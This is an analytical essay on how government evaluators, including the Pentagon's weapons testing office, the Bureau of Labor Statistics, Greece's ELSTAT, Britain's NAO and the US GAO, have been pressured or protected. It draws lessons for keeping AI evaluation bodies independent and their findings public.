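On 27 May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons testing office, DOT&E, to be reorganised. His plan cut about 74% of its staff and almost 80% of its budget. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant work the law did not require, and he estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). That is 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion defence budget the Pentagon later proposed for 2027. A defence secretary may reasonably look for waste in a testing office, but the Pentagon did not give Congress the review when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for it.

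GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit requested by a Senate committee, examined the effects of the order. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, and 30 posts afterwards. GAO's breakdown by unit adds up to 45 posts in January 2026, so the office had regained some, but the breakdown accounts for only 89 of the original 126. The office's oversight list fell from 265 weapons programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The staff cuts do not explain every removal, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes.

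GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff told it that they had to cover more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know, and the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. Hegseth had also ended the office's contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the Pentagon's raw test data, and for about two months staff could not use the institute's central collection. The office lost the senior civilians whose rank had put it on a more equal footing with the generals and admirals in charge of weapons programmes. Although the statute still gave the director access to everything, the office had few staff left to use that access.

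Hegseth's stated reason was efficiency. An October 2025 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cites press reports suggesting that he was retaliating because DOT&E had put Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, on its oversight list. The letter contains no evidence of its own. If the reports are right, he punished the office for deciding to examine a programme, before it had found anything. An overseer who can punish an office for what it chooses to examine may not need to interfere with its findings.

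The Republican-controlled Congress responded in December 2025 with an Act requiring the secretary to request enough money for the office's legal duties. The administration nevertheless proposed cutting the office's budget for 2027 by two-thirds, according to Responsible Statecraft. The Act also told the director to ensure that testing supports the objectives of the Pentagon's buying system. That wording is harmless if the objective is a weapon that works, but officials who want to buy a weapon quickly could cite it against a slow test. Congress had rejected a blunter proposal for 2015, which would have told the office not to impede programmes unnecessarily.

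### The reports disappear

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the government issues only after an FBI background check. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) quotes the department's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". At her confirmation hearing a year earlier, Henninger had promised Senator Warren that the reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

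The Pentagon's worry is reasonable. One year's report may mention a radar's weakness and another year's may name the ships that carry the radar, and an AI system can search decades of reports for such details much faster than an analyst can. But this is a better reason to write future reports carefully than to hide old ones, which foreign governments have had years to download. The restriction was also incomplete. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found on 17 August that many files still opened for anyone who had the direct link, and put copies on its own website.

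POGO argues that the removal appears to break two laws. Section 139 requires that Congress receive an unclassified version of the report that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls", but it does not require publication. Section 122a requires public posting, with an exemption for national security that POGO's article does not discuss. The posting requirement applies only to reports submitted after 26 December 2013, so it never covered roughly half of the collection. POGO has a good case for the later reports unless Hegseth invoked the exemption. The law gives that decision to the secretary, but the department's statement attributes the restriction to Henninger.

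Officials had tried other ways of limiting the reports. Robert Behler, an earlier director, reportedly considered classifying them. In 2021, under President Biden, the Pentagon planned a detailed report for officials and lawmakers and a less detailed one for the public. Warren objected, according to Defense Daily. Congress ruled this out in 2022 by adding the words about safeguarding and dissemination controls. It did not strengthen the website requirement, which was the weaker of the two rules in 2026.

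Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth on 12 August, asking him to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They also asked him to answer 26 numbered questions by 26 August, including what analysis had led to the removal and when the reports would return. By early December, there was no public sign that Hegseth had replied or restored the reports.

### Who can enforce a duty to publish

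A lawsuit over the missing web pages would have an uncertain outcome. The Pentagon could rely on the word "practicable" and on the national security exemption, and judges are reluctant to overrule the executive on security. A requester has a firmer basis under the Freedom of Information Act, because calling a document "controlled" does not in itself exempt it. But a contested case can last until the report is no longer useful, especially if the Pentagon is about to decide whether to buy the weapon.

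Congress can act faster by withholding money, for instance by holding back part of the secretary's travel budget until the reports are online. The House Armed Services Committee has already proposed limiting the travel funds of the secretary's office in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, though not necessarily for this reason. The penalty has to fall on whoever is blocking publication, because cutting DOT&E's own budget would punish the evaluator for the secretary's conduct and weaken the office further than he already has.

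Committees can also demand answers, but Warren and Norcross, like Khanna when he asked about CAISI, were in the minority. Their position will soon improve, because Democrats won both houses in November and take over the committees on 3 January 2027, four weeks before the next annual report is due. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) expects most of the senior Democrats on the armed services subcommittees, who include Warren and Norcross, to become chairs. But a duty to publish should not depend on an election to be effective.

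The simplest remedy is for a congressional committee to publish the report itself, which would not need the Pentagon's cooperation. Section 139 requires the director to give Congress a version that anyone may read, so a committee could post it on the day it arrives. Simultaneous delivery to Congress matters more than the duty to post the report on a website, because the secretary cannot control Congress's copy. An AI evaluation body could likewise be legally required to send each public summary to a legislature or national library as well as to its minister. The proposed law for CAISI would make publication optional and impose no such duty.

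Under the 1983 law, the Pentagon also could not decide to move a major weapon into full production until the relevant committees had received the director's report on it. The law still makes full production wait for the first round of operational testing, according to PolicyRisk's *§4171 Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*. This gives officials who want the weapon a reason to get the testing done without anyone having to sue them.

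A government could similarly refuse to buy an AI model until the evaluator had published its summary. Any published summary should meet the condition, whatever its findings, or buyers would press the evaluator for a favourable one. Buyers might also try to get around the condition. GAO raised concerns that the armed services were using faster buying routes to avoid operational and live-fire tests. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such route were on DOT&E's list, even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in 2024 for more oversight of them.

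### Keeping secrets without burying the finding

Some test results are dangerous to publish. Putting them in a classified annex lets the public read the rest of the report, while people with security clearance can also read the sensitive details. Congress does this with defence spending. For the 2026 defence budget, the Senate Appropriations Committee published an explanatory statement and covered secret programmes in a classified annex.

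The main risk is that officials move embarrassing material into the annex along with what is dangerous to publish. The law could prevent this by listing what the public part must contain. For a weapon, that might be whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon proved effective, both of which the 1983 law required the director's reports on individual weapons to cover. For an AI model, it might be which dangers the evaluator tested for, what it concluded about each and how confident it was. The annex could hold the prompts that defeated the safeguards. Someone outside the department, such as a cleared auditor or committee member, would have to read both parts and confirm that the public one was a fair summary.

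A short delay is better when the danger will pass, for instance because a developer can fix a flaw in a few weeks. GAO issued a classified report on American munitions on 24 September 2026 and released a public version in November. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* noted that the report's title, number and date were public from the start. The title mentioned "persistent shortages", so readers knew the main problem weeks before they could read the evidence.

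The public can know that a report exists even when its contents are secret. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025) is entirely classified, but the inspector general's website lists its title and number, with instructions for requesting it. Section 122a similarly requires the secretary to publish a list every six months of the reports that the department was legally required to send to Congress, including each report's title, its delivery date and the law that required it. If AI evaluators had to keep such a list, a minister could still withhold a report's contents for a time, but people would know which report to request.

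The length of a delay in publication should be fixed before anyone knows the test result. Ninety days might suit a software flaw, after which the findings would be published automatically unless an official signed an extension. Without an automatic end, officials can extend the delay until the model has been on sale for a year and few people still care about the findings.

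## Statisticians punished for their figures

Official statisticians, like AI evaluators, produce findings that can embarrass the governments that pay them. In the United States, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a weak jobs report in August 2025. In Greece, prosecutors pursued Andreas Georgiou, who had revised the country's deficit upward, and the courts took about fifteen years to clear him. Dismissal and prosecution are ordinary ways to hold officials accountable, but in both cases they followed the release of unwelcome figures.

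### A weak jobs report

On 1 August 2025 the BLS reported that American employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000, to 19,000 and 14,000, which brought the three-month average down to 35,000. Wealth Professional's *Trump says the jobs data was “rigged”* calls this the largest two-month downward revision since the early COVID-19 crisis. Value the Markets' *Trump removes official overseeing jobs data after dismal employment report* gives the earlier estimate for May as 125,000, but that was probably the size of the cut. The estimate for June fell by 133,000, which leaves a cut of 125,000 for May and implies an earlier estimate of 144,000.

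Trump dismissed McEntarfer within hours of the jobs report. He wrote that she had "faked the Jobs Numbers before the Election" to help Kamala Harris, in a post quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires top labor statistics official after weak jobs report*. He also called the new report rigged. Camino Gonzalez (2025) notes in *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report* that he offered no evidence.

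Each month the bureau asks more than 100,000 businesses and public agencies how many people they employ. It publishes a first estimate before all of them have answered, then revises it in each of the next two months as late answers arrive. It also recalculates its adjustment for seasonal patterns, such as schools closing for the summer. Once a year, it checks the results against employers' tax records. The bureau attributed the May and June revisions to additional answers and the seasonal recalculation.

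McEntarfer could hardly have faked a figure alone. According to PBS, the commissioner is the bureau's only political appointee among hundreds of career civil servants. The staff finish the estimates before the commissioner sees them. A commissioner could push for a change in method, but many people would notice. Trump's accusation also fits badly with what the bureau published before the election. In August 2024 it announced that it had probably overcounted jobs by 818,000 in the year to March, and its last report before the vote showed a gain of only 12,000 jobs.

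Critics had a better argument about accuracy. *BLS Employment Report Errors Have Been Four Times Larger than Usual* (2025), from the conservative media-watch site NewsBusters, compares recent errors with those of earlier years. Large errors are a good reason to examine the survey, for instance to see whether too few employers answer on time. A commissioner who ignored the results of such a review might deserve to lose the job. But Trump did not wait for a review, and a large revision is not evidence of fraud.

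Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer defended the dismissal more mildly. In remarks carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), she said the president was replacing "Biden's Commissioner" so that Americans could trust the data. Trump had left McEntarfer in place for six months, though new presidents often want their own appointees. He named the figures as his reason for dismissing her, whereas people can only guess why CAISI's director was removed.

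McEntarfer's deputy, William Wiatrowski, became acting head. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, to replace her, but the White House withdrew the nomination in September. On 5 September the bureau reported a gain of only 22,000 jobs for August and revised June's small gain to a loss of 13,000. The staff evidently kept publishing bad news, at least in the short run and under a career official. That is weaker evidence of what they would do under a commissioner whom Trump had chosen because he disliked the previous one's numbers.

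The effect on public trust is harder to establish. The economist Arin Dube warned on the day of the dismissal that it threatened to destroy trust in all government statistics. To test that prediction, researchers would have to compare answers to the same survey question from before and after the dismissal. A fall in trust could still come from either the dismissal or the president's claim that the figures were rigged.

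### Greece's 15.4% deficit

By 2010, other European governments had learnt to distrust Greece's public accounts. Under international pressure, Greece set up an independent statistics authority, ELSTAT, and in August appointed Georgiou, a statistician from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), as its president. On 10 November he sent Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, a revised 2009 deficit of 15.4% of GDP, up from the 13.6% that Greece had reported that April. Bankingnews' *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) also gives the 15.4% figure.

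Eurostat accepted the new figure. According to Greek Reporter, the court file included a Eurostat document confirming that Georgiou's data followed its rules. *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025) points out that Greek governments also endorsed Georgiou's data. Xafa openly supports him, but governments of different parties did keep using his numbers while prosecutors pursued him.

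The numbers mattered because Greece's lenders demanded spending cuts, and many Greeks believed somebody had exaggerated the deficit to justify them. In December 2014, a month before he became prime minister, Alexis Tsipras asked in a speech why ELSTAT had "really" inflated the deficit. Xafa quotes the remark in another article.

Georgiou faced several sets of proceedings.

| Accusation | Decisions along the way | How it ended |
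|---|---|---|
| He inflated the deficit and so harmed the state | Judges cleared him twice, and the Supreme Court annulled both decisions | Judges cleared him a third time in 2019 |
| He kept a post at the IMF after joining ELSTAT | A court acquitted him in 2016, and the prosecutor appealed | The appeal court acquitted him in 2017 |
| He failed to convene ELSTAT's board from November 2010 to September 2011 | A court acquitted him in 2016, and the prosecutor appealed | The appeal court acquitted him in 2017 |
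| He sent the 2009 deficit to Eurostat without the board's consent | A court acquitted him in 2016, the appeal court convicted him in 2017, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018 | The Supreme Court annulled the conviction in 2026 |
| Simple slander (criminal case) | A court gave him a suspended one-year sentence in 2016, and an appeal court upheld it | The Supreme Court annulled the ruling for legal errors |
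| Simple slander (civil case) | A court ordered him in 2017 to pay damages and publish an apology, and an appeal court upheld this in 2021 | The Supreme Court annulled the appeal ruling in 2023 |

The most serious accusation was about the deficit itself. The American Statistical Association (2018), which protested when the Supreme Court annulled the second decision in his favour, reports the charge as "complicity against the state".

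The American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021) explains that a true statement could count as "simple slander" under Greek law if it damaged someone's reputation. Someone who corrects an official figure usually implies that the people who produced the old one made mistakes. Under such a law, an AI evaluator could correctly identify flaws in a safety report and still owe damages to the person who wrote it.

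### The conviction over a board vote

The one conviction for breach of duty was Georgiou's, for sending the deficit figure to Eurostat without the consent of ELSTAT's seven-member board. Greek law required "ELSTAT" to compile and publish the country's statistics, and the appeal court took "ELSTAT" to mean the board as a body. It held that Georgiou had bypassed the board to increase his own power, and gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence. The prosecutor had accused him of trying to make ELSTAT "a one man's authority" (Proto Thema, 2017).

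Georgiou relied on Principle 1.4 of the European Statistics Code of Practice, which gives the heads of statistics offices "sole responsibility" for methods and for the content and timing of releases. He asked Greece's Supreme Court to have the EU's Court of Justice interpret the principle. The Supreme Court rejected his appeal in June 2018 without mentioning the request.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Georgiou v. Greece* (2023) held unanimously that this silence had violated his right to a fair trial. The judges found that a court of last resort must give reasons for refusing such a request, and that Greece should reopen the case if he asked. His supporters often describe the judgment as a vindication, although it did not decide whether Principle 1.4 protected him or whether the deficit figure was correct.

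The Greek government challenged the judgment in June 2023 and withdrew its challenge in July, according to Amstat News (2023). By August 2025 the Greek Supreme Court had agreed to reopen the case, and the International Statistical Institute (ISI, 2025) welcomed the decision. *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (Il Sole 24 Ore, 2026) reported the annulment, which came in September 2026, eleven years after Georgiou left ELSTAT.

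None of this changed the 2009 deficit. It may have changed how later statisticians behaved, but published figures can't show that, because a statistician could produce the same cautious estimate out of fear or honest judgment.

### How a procedural charge can punish a finding

Prosecutors could convict Georgiou over the board vote without showing that his 15.4% deficit figure was wrong. Showing that would have been difficult, since Eurostat backed him and judges cleared him of inflating the deficit every time they considered it. Nobody disputed that he had sent the figure without a vote. An opponent who can't refute a finding can therefore search the evaluator's conduct for a broken rule, and any large organisation has probably broken one. This has the same effect as an overseer checking records only after warnings.

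The rule that the appeal court read into Greek law was also faulty because it in effect let the board change or block a finding before release. If the board had to consent to the deficit figure, it could also refuse. How much the state borrowed in 2009 is a question of fact, which a board can't settle by vote as it can a budget or an office lease.

The prosecutor's complaint did raise a reasonable worry that nobody may catch mistakes in an office where one person decides everything. ELSTAT could have addressed this without giving its board a veto. Georgiou could have shown the board his figures and methods, answered its questions and published any objections alongside the result. The Pentagon's testing office similarly prints the armed services' comments in an appendix.

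Observers can sometimes tell a genuine procedural complaint from a pretext by checking whether anyone enforces the rule after a welcome result and whether the penalty fits the lapse. If Georgiou should have consulted the board, a court could have ordered him to do so and to publish the board's response. A prison sentence, even a suspended one, makes more sense as a response to the harm people thought the figure had done.

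An AI evaluation body could reduce this risk by removing the report's conclusions from the file before outside reviewers judge a procedural complaint. Without knowing whether the report had embarrassed anyone, the reviewers could decide whether staff had kept proper records or declared their shareholdings. This would not work for every complaint, because a dispute over a scoring rule usually reveals the score.

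### Four kinds of removal protection

Few governments prosecute their statisticians, but many can dismiss them. Laws that protect the head of a public body usually combine some of four rules.

| Rule | What it would have done for McEntarfer | Position for US executive officials since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed term of office | Nothing: she had a four-year term, but the president could end it early | Valid if the president can still dismiss the official |
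| Dismissal only for cause, such as neglect or misconduct | Trump would have needed evidence, and she could have challenged it in court | Invalid for heads of agencies with substantial executive power; unsettled for some others |
| Stated reasons, usually sent to the legislature | Little: he gave his reason anyway | The Supreme Court has not ruled on it |
| Consent of a second body, such as the Senate | Trump would have had to persuade a majority of senators | Invalid since 1926 |

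A fixed term mainly removes an official's worry about reappointment, and it helps most when it outlasts the term of the politician who appointed them. A duty to state reasons for a dismissal helps only if somebody acts on those reasons. American law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an internal watchdog in a federal agency. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without doing so. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

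Allowing dismissal only for cause gives stronger protection, but how much stronger depends on who decides what counts as a cause. Growing errors in a survey could count as "inefficiency", and a president might use them as a pretext. The official therefore needs a hearing and access to a court. Requiring a second body's consent avoids arguments over definitions, but a majority loyal to the president may agree to the dismissal, and a hostile majority may protect an incompetent official to frustrate the president.

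### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

The US Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials but, apart from impeachment, does not specify who may remove them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court considered a law that required the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster. President Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without that consent. The Court sided with Wilson, reasoning that a president who must execute the laws has to be able to remove the people who execute them on his behalf.

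Nine years later, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* created a large exception. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court unanimously upheld the law. It described the FTC as a body that aided Congress and the courts and used no executive power. Congress later gave similar protection to members of dozens of other commissions.

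The Court later narrowed the exception. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), it allowed protection from removal for a special prosecutor with limited duties but conceded that the FTC's powers were at least partly executive. *Seila Law* (2020) struck down that protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so agencies with one head were already less secure than commissions.

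Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the majority held that the president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who uses such powers.

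The dissenting justices replied that the Constitution has no clause about removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. They also predicted "chaos" over which officials the decision covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The majority left several groups out of its ruling. It excluded the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct history. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court left in place an order that keeps Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, in office while she fights her dismissal. The Congressional Research Service reads this as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, stresses the narrower ground that the administration had not let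 Cook argue her case. Cook may still lose because, as Ballotpedia notes, the Court said the outcome would depend partly on the facts.

The majority also did not decide the position of specialist courts such as the Tax Court, or of "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. It recognised that some bodies created by Congress have no executive power, citing an earlier case that described powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as possibly only helping Congress make laws.

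### The case for dismissal at will

The majority argued mainly that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, so if the president can't dismiss the commissioner either, voters have nobody to hold accountable for a bad decision. Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, says in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that it made the same argument to the Court. The majority added that officials protected from the president often come to depend on Congress instead. It also quoted President Grant, who asked how officials were likely to serve an administration they knew did not trust them.

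This argument is persuasive for an agency that fines companies or writes rules, because those decisions involve values and voters should be able to change them. It is much less persuasive for an official who counts jobs. Voters do not need the president to be responsible for the jobs figure, and a president who can punish officials for unfavorable figures is harder for them to judge.

The warning about Congress also applies to AI evaluators. A testing body free of White House control could start writing its reports to please the congressional committee that controls its budget.

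### What Congress can still do

Whether Congress may protect the head of an AI evaluation body inside the executive branch now depends largely on the body's powers. If it only tests models and reports the results, its lawyers could argue that its work is "investigative and informative" and that its head may therefore be protected. The argument is uncertain because the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned such powers but declined to define the limits of executive power. The Court also said that Congress may create independent agencies to assist Congress but may not "foist" them on the president. A center that belongs to the Commerce Department and advises the White House looks more like part of the president's staff than an aid to Congress.

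Giving the evaluator more powers would weaken the argument further. The Great American AI Act would have CAISI license private verifiers, and a body that decides which companies may do business is much closer to the FTC. A legislature that wants to protect its evaluator should therefore give licensing and enforcement to another body.

CAISI's director might have a better argument for protection from removal as an inferior officer. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of certain officers appointed by the head of a department. The president could still dismiss the secretary at will, so the director would have only one layer of protection, whereas the arrangement the Court rejected in 2010 had two. But *Slaughter* may have undermined those older decisions. Gillian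 Metzger, an administrative law specialist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

Congress could avoid the problem by placing the evaluator under its own authority, as it does with its auditors. It could also require the Senate to confirm the evaluator's head, one of the remaining options the Congressional Research Service lists. Senators could then reject a replacement the president chose to produce more favorable findings, but they could not prevent the original dismissal.

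Rules about how an agency does its work may be legally safer than rules about its head. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. A duty to publish by a fixed date would bind an acting head as much as a permanent one. The BLS announces the dates of its jobs reports well in advance, so when a government shutdown held up the report due on 3 October 2025, anyone could see that it was missing. The bureau published it on 20 November.

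## National audit offices

National auditors regularly embarrass the governments they audit. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) reports to Parliament, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports to Congress. No prime minister or president acting alone can dismiss the head of either office. After a scandal over the NAO head's flights and restaurant bills, Britain also had to find a way to supervise the head's conduct without supervising the audits.

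### One person with complete discretion

The NAO has about 1,100 staff, but the law leaves audit judgements to one person, the Comptroller and Auditor General (C&AG). The C&AG certifies departments' accounts and carries out value-for-money studies, which examine whether public bodies use their resources economically, efficiently and effectively. The *National Audit Act 1983* made the C&AG an officer of the House of Commons with "complete discretion" in carrying out the role, including over whether to start a study. The Public Accounts Committee may propose subjects, which the C&AG must consider but can decline.

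The prime minister moves the Commons motion to appoint the UK's Comptroller and Auditor General (C&AG), but needs the consent of the MP who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, by convention a member of the opposition. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* limits each C&AG to a single term of ten years, so nobody can influence a C&AG by offering reappointment. No part of the salary may depend on performance, and the money comes from a fund that Parliament does not vote on each year. For two years after leaving office, a former C&AG may not work for the government or for any body that the C&AG audits.

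Removing the C&AG requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament. The 2011 Act lists no grounds for removal, so the Houses could lawfully remove a C&AG over an unwelcome report. But they would have to do it in public, and governments seldom have a majority in the House of Lords.

The 1983 Act does not let the C&AG use value-for-money studies to question the merits of a department's policy objectives. The C&AG can report that a railway will cost twice the original estimate, but not that Britain should have built hospitals instead. A similar clause for an AI evaluator would need careful wording, or a minister could dismiss any alarming measurement as a comment on policy.

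### Sir John Bourn's expenses

John Bourn became C&AG in 1988, when the post had no time limit. *The spending watchdog and his lavish ways* (Russell, 2007) reported that he had spent £336,000 on international travel in three years and that his wife had joined him on 22 of the trips. He had also entertained contacts at 164 meals, at an average cost of £154. BAE, a defence company, took him to the British Grand Prix, and the computer supplier EDS took him to a polo event. Accepting this hospitality was arguably worse than hosting the meals, since the NAO reports on what the government buys from such companies.

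The Public Accounts Commission, the group of MPs that oversees the NAO, investigated Bourn's expenses in June 2007. It found "no evidence of impropriety", because Bourn had kept to the existing rules. In July it tightened those rules without giving anyone a say over audits. The C&AG would follow the same rules on expenses as the most senior civil servants. The chair of the NAO's audit committee would review planned spending and could take any concern to the Commission, which would also receive independently audited figures every six months.

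Bourn refused calls to resign in October but left at the end of January 2008. According to The Independent's *Spending watchdog steps down after expenses row*, he attributed his departure to a change in company law that made the job incompatible with his other post as a regulator of the auditing profession.

An auditor's expenses can be used to attack them for damaging reports, just as the missing board vote was used against Georgiou in Greece. There is little sign that this happened to Bourn. Norman Baker, the politician who called loudest for him to go, was a Liberal Democrat in opposition, with no department of his own to protect from the NAO. The Commission's remedy also addressed the lapse itself, changing the rules on expenses and leaving the reports alone. The NAO now publishes its senior managers' claims. The present C&AG, Gareth Davies, claimed £4,160.78 for the six months to March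 2024 (National Audit Office, *Senior management travel expenses claimed*, 2024), less than half the cost of Bourn's trip to San Francisco.

### Splitting the office from the judgement

The Commission also asked John Tiner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, to review how the NAO was run. His *Review of the National Audit Office's Corporate Governance* (2008) argued that a C&AG needs both legal powers and the moral authority of a well-run office.

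Tiner's review for the Public Accounts Commission compared three designs. Parliament could leave the law alone and tell each new Comptroller and Auditor General (C&AG) what standards it expected, but a C&AG with complete authority might come to neglect them. It could transfer all the powers to a board, but Tiner saw a "fatal flaw" in making a board responsible for audit judgements. He thought an experienced individual makes these best and should answer for them personally. He recommended a third design, in which a board would oversee the office but the C&AG alone would decide the audits' conclusions and how to word them in the reports.

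Tiner wanted the board to set the office's priorities and divide its resources between broad areas of work. In its reply, the House of Commons' *Select Committee on Public Accounts Fifteenth Report*, the Commission agreed that the old arrangements had put independence first at the expense of good governance, but insisted that the board should not be able to prevent or order an audit. The board could challenge the C&AG's choice, and the C&AG could go ahead anyway. The Commission was right, because a board that can refuse an audit can avoid a finding without changing a report.

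Parliament enacted most of this in 2011.

| Matter | Before the reforms | Under the 2011 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Term of office | No limit | Ten years, once only |
| Board | The C&AG chose the outside members | Five of the nine members are outsiders, whom the C&AG does not choose |
| Budget | The C&AG drew it up and the Commission could change it | The board and the C&AG draw it up together and the Commission can change it |
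| Supervision of the C&AG | No board with legal powers | The board must monitor the C&AG's work and may give advice, which the C&AG must consider |
| Choice of studies | The C&AG alone | The C&AG alone |
| Audit conclusions | The C&AG alone | The C&AG alone |

The Act also requires a code of practice that restricts what the board's outside members may say in public about the C&AG's work. The code stops them from disowning a report in the newspapers, but they can still argue with the C&AG in meetings.

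The UK National Audit Office's (NAO's) budget is the weak point in its independence. The NAO's strategy sets a maximum for the resources available to the Comptroller and Auditor General, and the Public Accounts Commission can lower that maximum. A hostile group of MPs could therefore cut the budget to punish the office for a report, though they would need some public justification and the cut would affect every other audit too.

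### Who audits the auditor

MPs question the C&AG about the NAO's budget every year. At the hearing recorded in the Public Accounts Committee's *NAO Main Estimates 2026-27* (2026), Davies asked for slightly less than the year before in real terms, citing better software and rent from spare office space. The MP Rupert Lowe asked whether a smaller and "more aggressive" NAO should do fewer audits in greater depth. Davies answered that two-thirds of the NAO's work is auditing accounts, which the law requires. The committee told the Commission the same day that it found the spending plans appropriate.

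The questioning was legitimate, and nobody asked Davies to change a conclusion. But the committee that advises on the NAO's budget is also the main user of its reports. Its members praised a recent study of the asylum system, and Davies said he wanted to know which work they found most useful. An auditor in that position could gradually come to favour subjects that the committee's MPs like.

The NAO appoints an outside firm, with the Commission's approval, to audit its accounts, and can also have the firm carry out value-for-money studies of the NAO. One of these, Crowe's *2025 Value for Money Governance Review* (2026), was very favourable. Crowe made no formal recommendations and developed its observations together with the NAO, relying heavily on interviews and a survey of the people who run it. The quality scores that Crowe reproduces are more useful. Outside reviewers found that all the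 financial audits they checked met the NAO's standards, while the NAO's internal reviewers passed only 71%. For value-for-money reports, the figures were 95% and 83%. The NAO does not seem to judge its own work leniently, though the two groups may have checked different audits.

Specialists can scrutinise the NAO's work more closely than MPs can. The Financial Reporting Council (2025), which regulates auditors, inspects a selection of the NAO's financial audits each year and publishes a report. It had raised concerns about quality, and Crowe credits a new audit quality board within the NAO with addressing them. An inspector can criticise the evidence behind an audit opinion but cannot rewrite the opinion.

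Audit offices also review one another. The National Audit Office of Estonia (2026) describes peer review as advice that colleagues from other countries give voluntarily, as distinct from an audit. The European Court of Auditors (2019) led a team from Poland and Britain that reviewed Lithuania's office. The team covered everything from staff training to performance audits, and followed up on the recommendations of an earlier review in 2014. Peers can also examine how a government treats its auditor, as they did in the seven reviews behind INTOSAI's *Cross-cutting Report* (2024). (INTOSAI is the international organisation of public audit offices.)

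Peer reviewers from other audit offices understand the work and have no power over any report, which is close to what O'Neill meant by intelligent accountability. But an office can decline a review, and reviewers may go easy on colleagues who will one day review them. The government institutes that test AI could adopt peer review. Canada's institute, for example, could examine AISI's scoring rules in confidence. Foreign reviewers would not have access to some of the tests, which involve secrets about weapons.

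### Who will lead the GAO

Congress founded the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 1921. It has nearly 3,000 employees and a budget of more than $900 million, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge' as Democrats question his independence*. Its head, the comptroller general, serves for 15 years. David Walker, a former comptroller general, told Marshall-Genzer (2026), in *Here's why you should care who leads the Government Accountability Office*, that Congress can remove a comptroller general only by impeachment or by a joint resolution that the president signs, for specific reasons such as inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. Congress has never removed one. The president cannot start the process, and Congress can override a veto of the resolution.

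These rules held up well in 2025. When the White House tried to place staff from DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, inside the GAO, the office refused, saying that it belonged to the legislative branch and that executive orders did not apply to it, according to Colorado Politics' *Senate and Trump on a collision course over the leadership of the GAO* (2025). The GAO also kept finding that the administration had illegally withheld money Congress had approved, 12 times by the count in IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say Whether His Administration* (2026). Russell Vought, who runs the White House budget office, told agencies to treat the GAO's opinions as non-binding and said that the GAO "shouldn't exist", but he could not stop it from issuing findings. Refusing to supply records is more dangerous because it can prevent a finding altogether. The Democratic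 senator Gary Peters accuses the budget office of withholding records in this way.

Gene Dodaro's term as comptroller general ended in December 2025, which allowed the president to nominate a successor. By law, a commission of ten members of Congress from both parties recommends at least three candidates to the president. In 2010 Congress had spent a year choosing Dodaro. It interviewed 13 applicants, and the Senate confirmed him without opposition, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’ as Dems*. This time the commission never met. In November 2026, after Republicans had lost the midterm elections but while they still controlled the Senate, Trump nominated Vought's deputy, Eric Ueland. A Senate committee approved him by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. The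 full Senate had not voted by 5 December.

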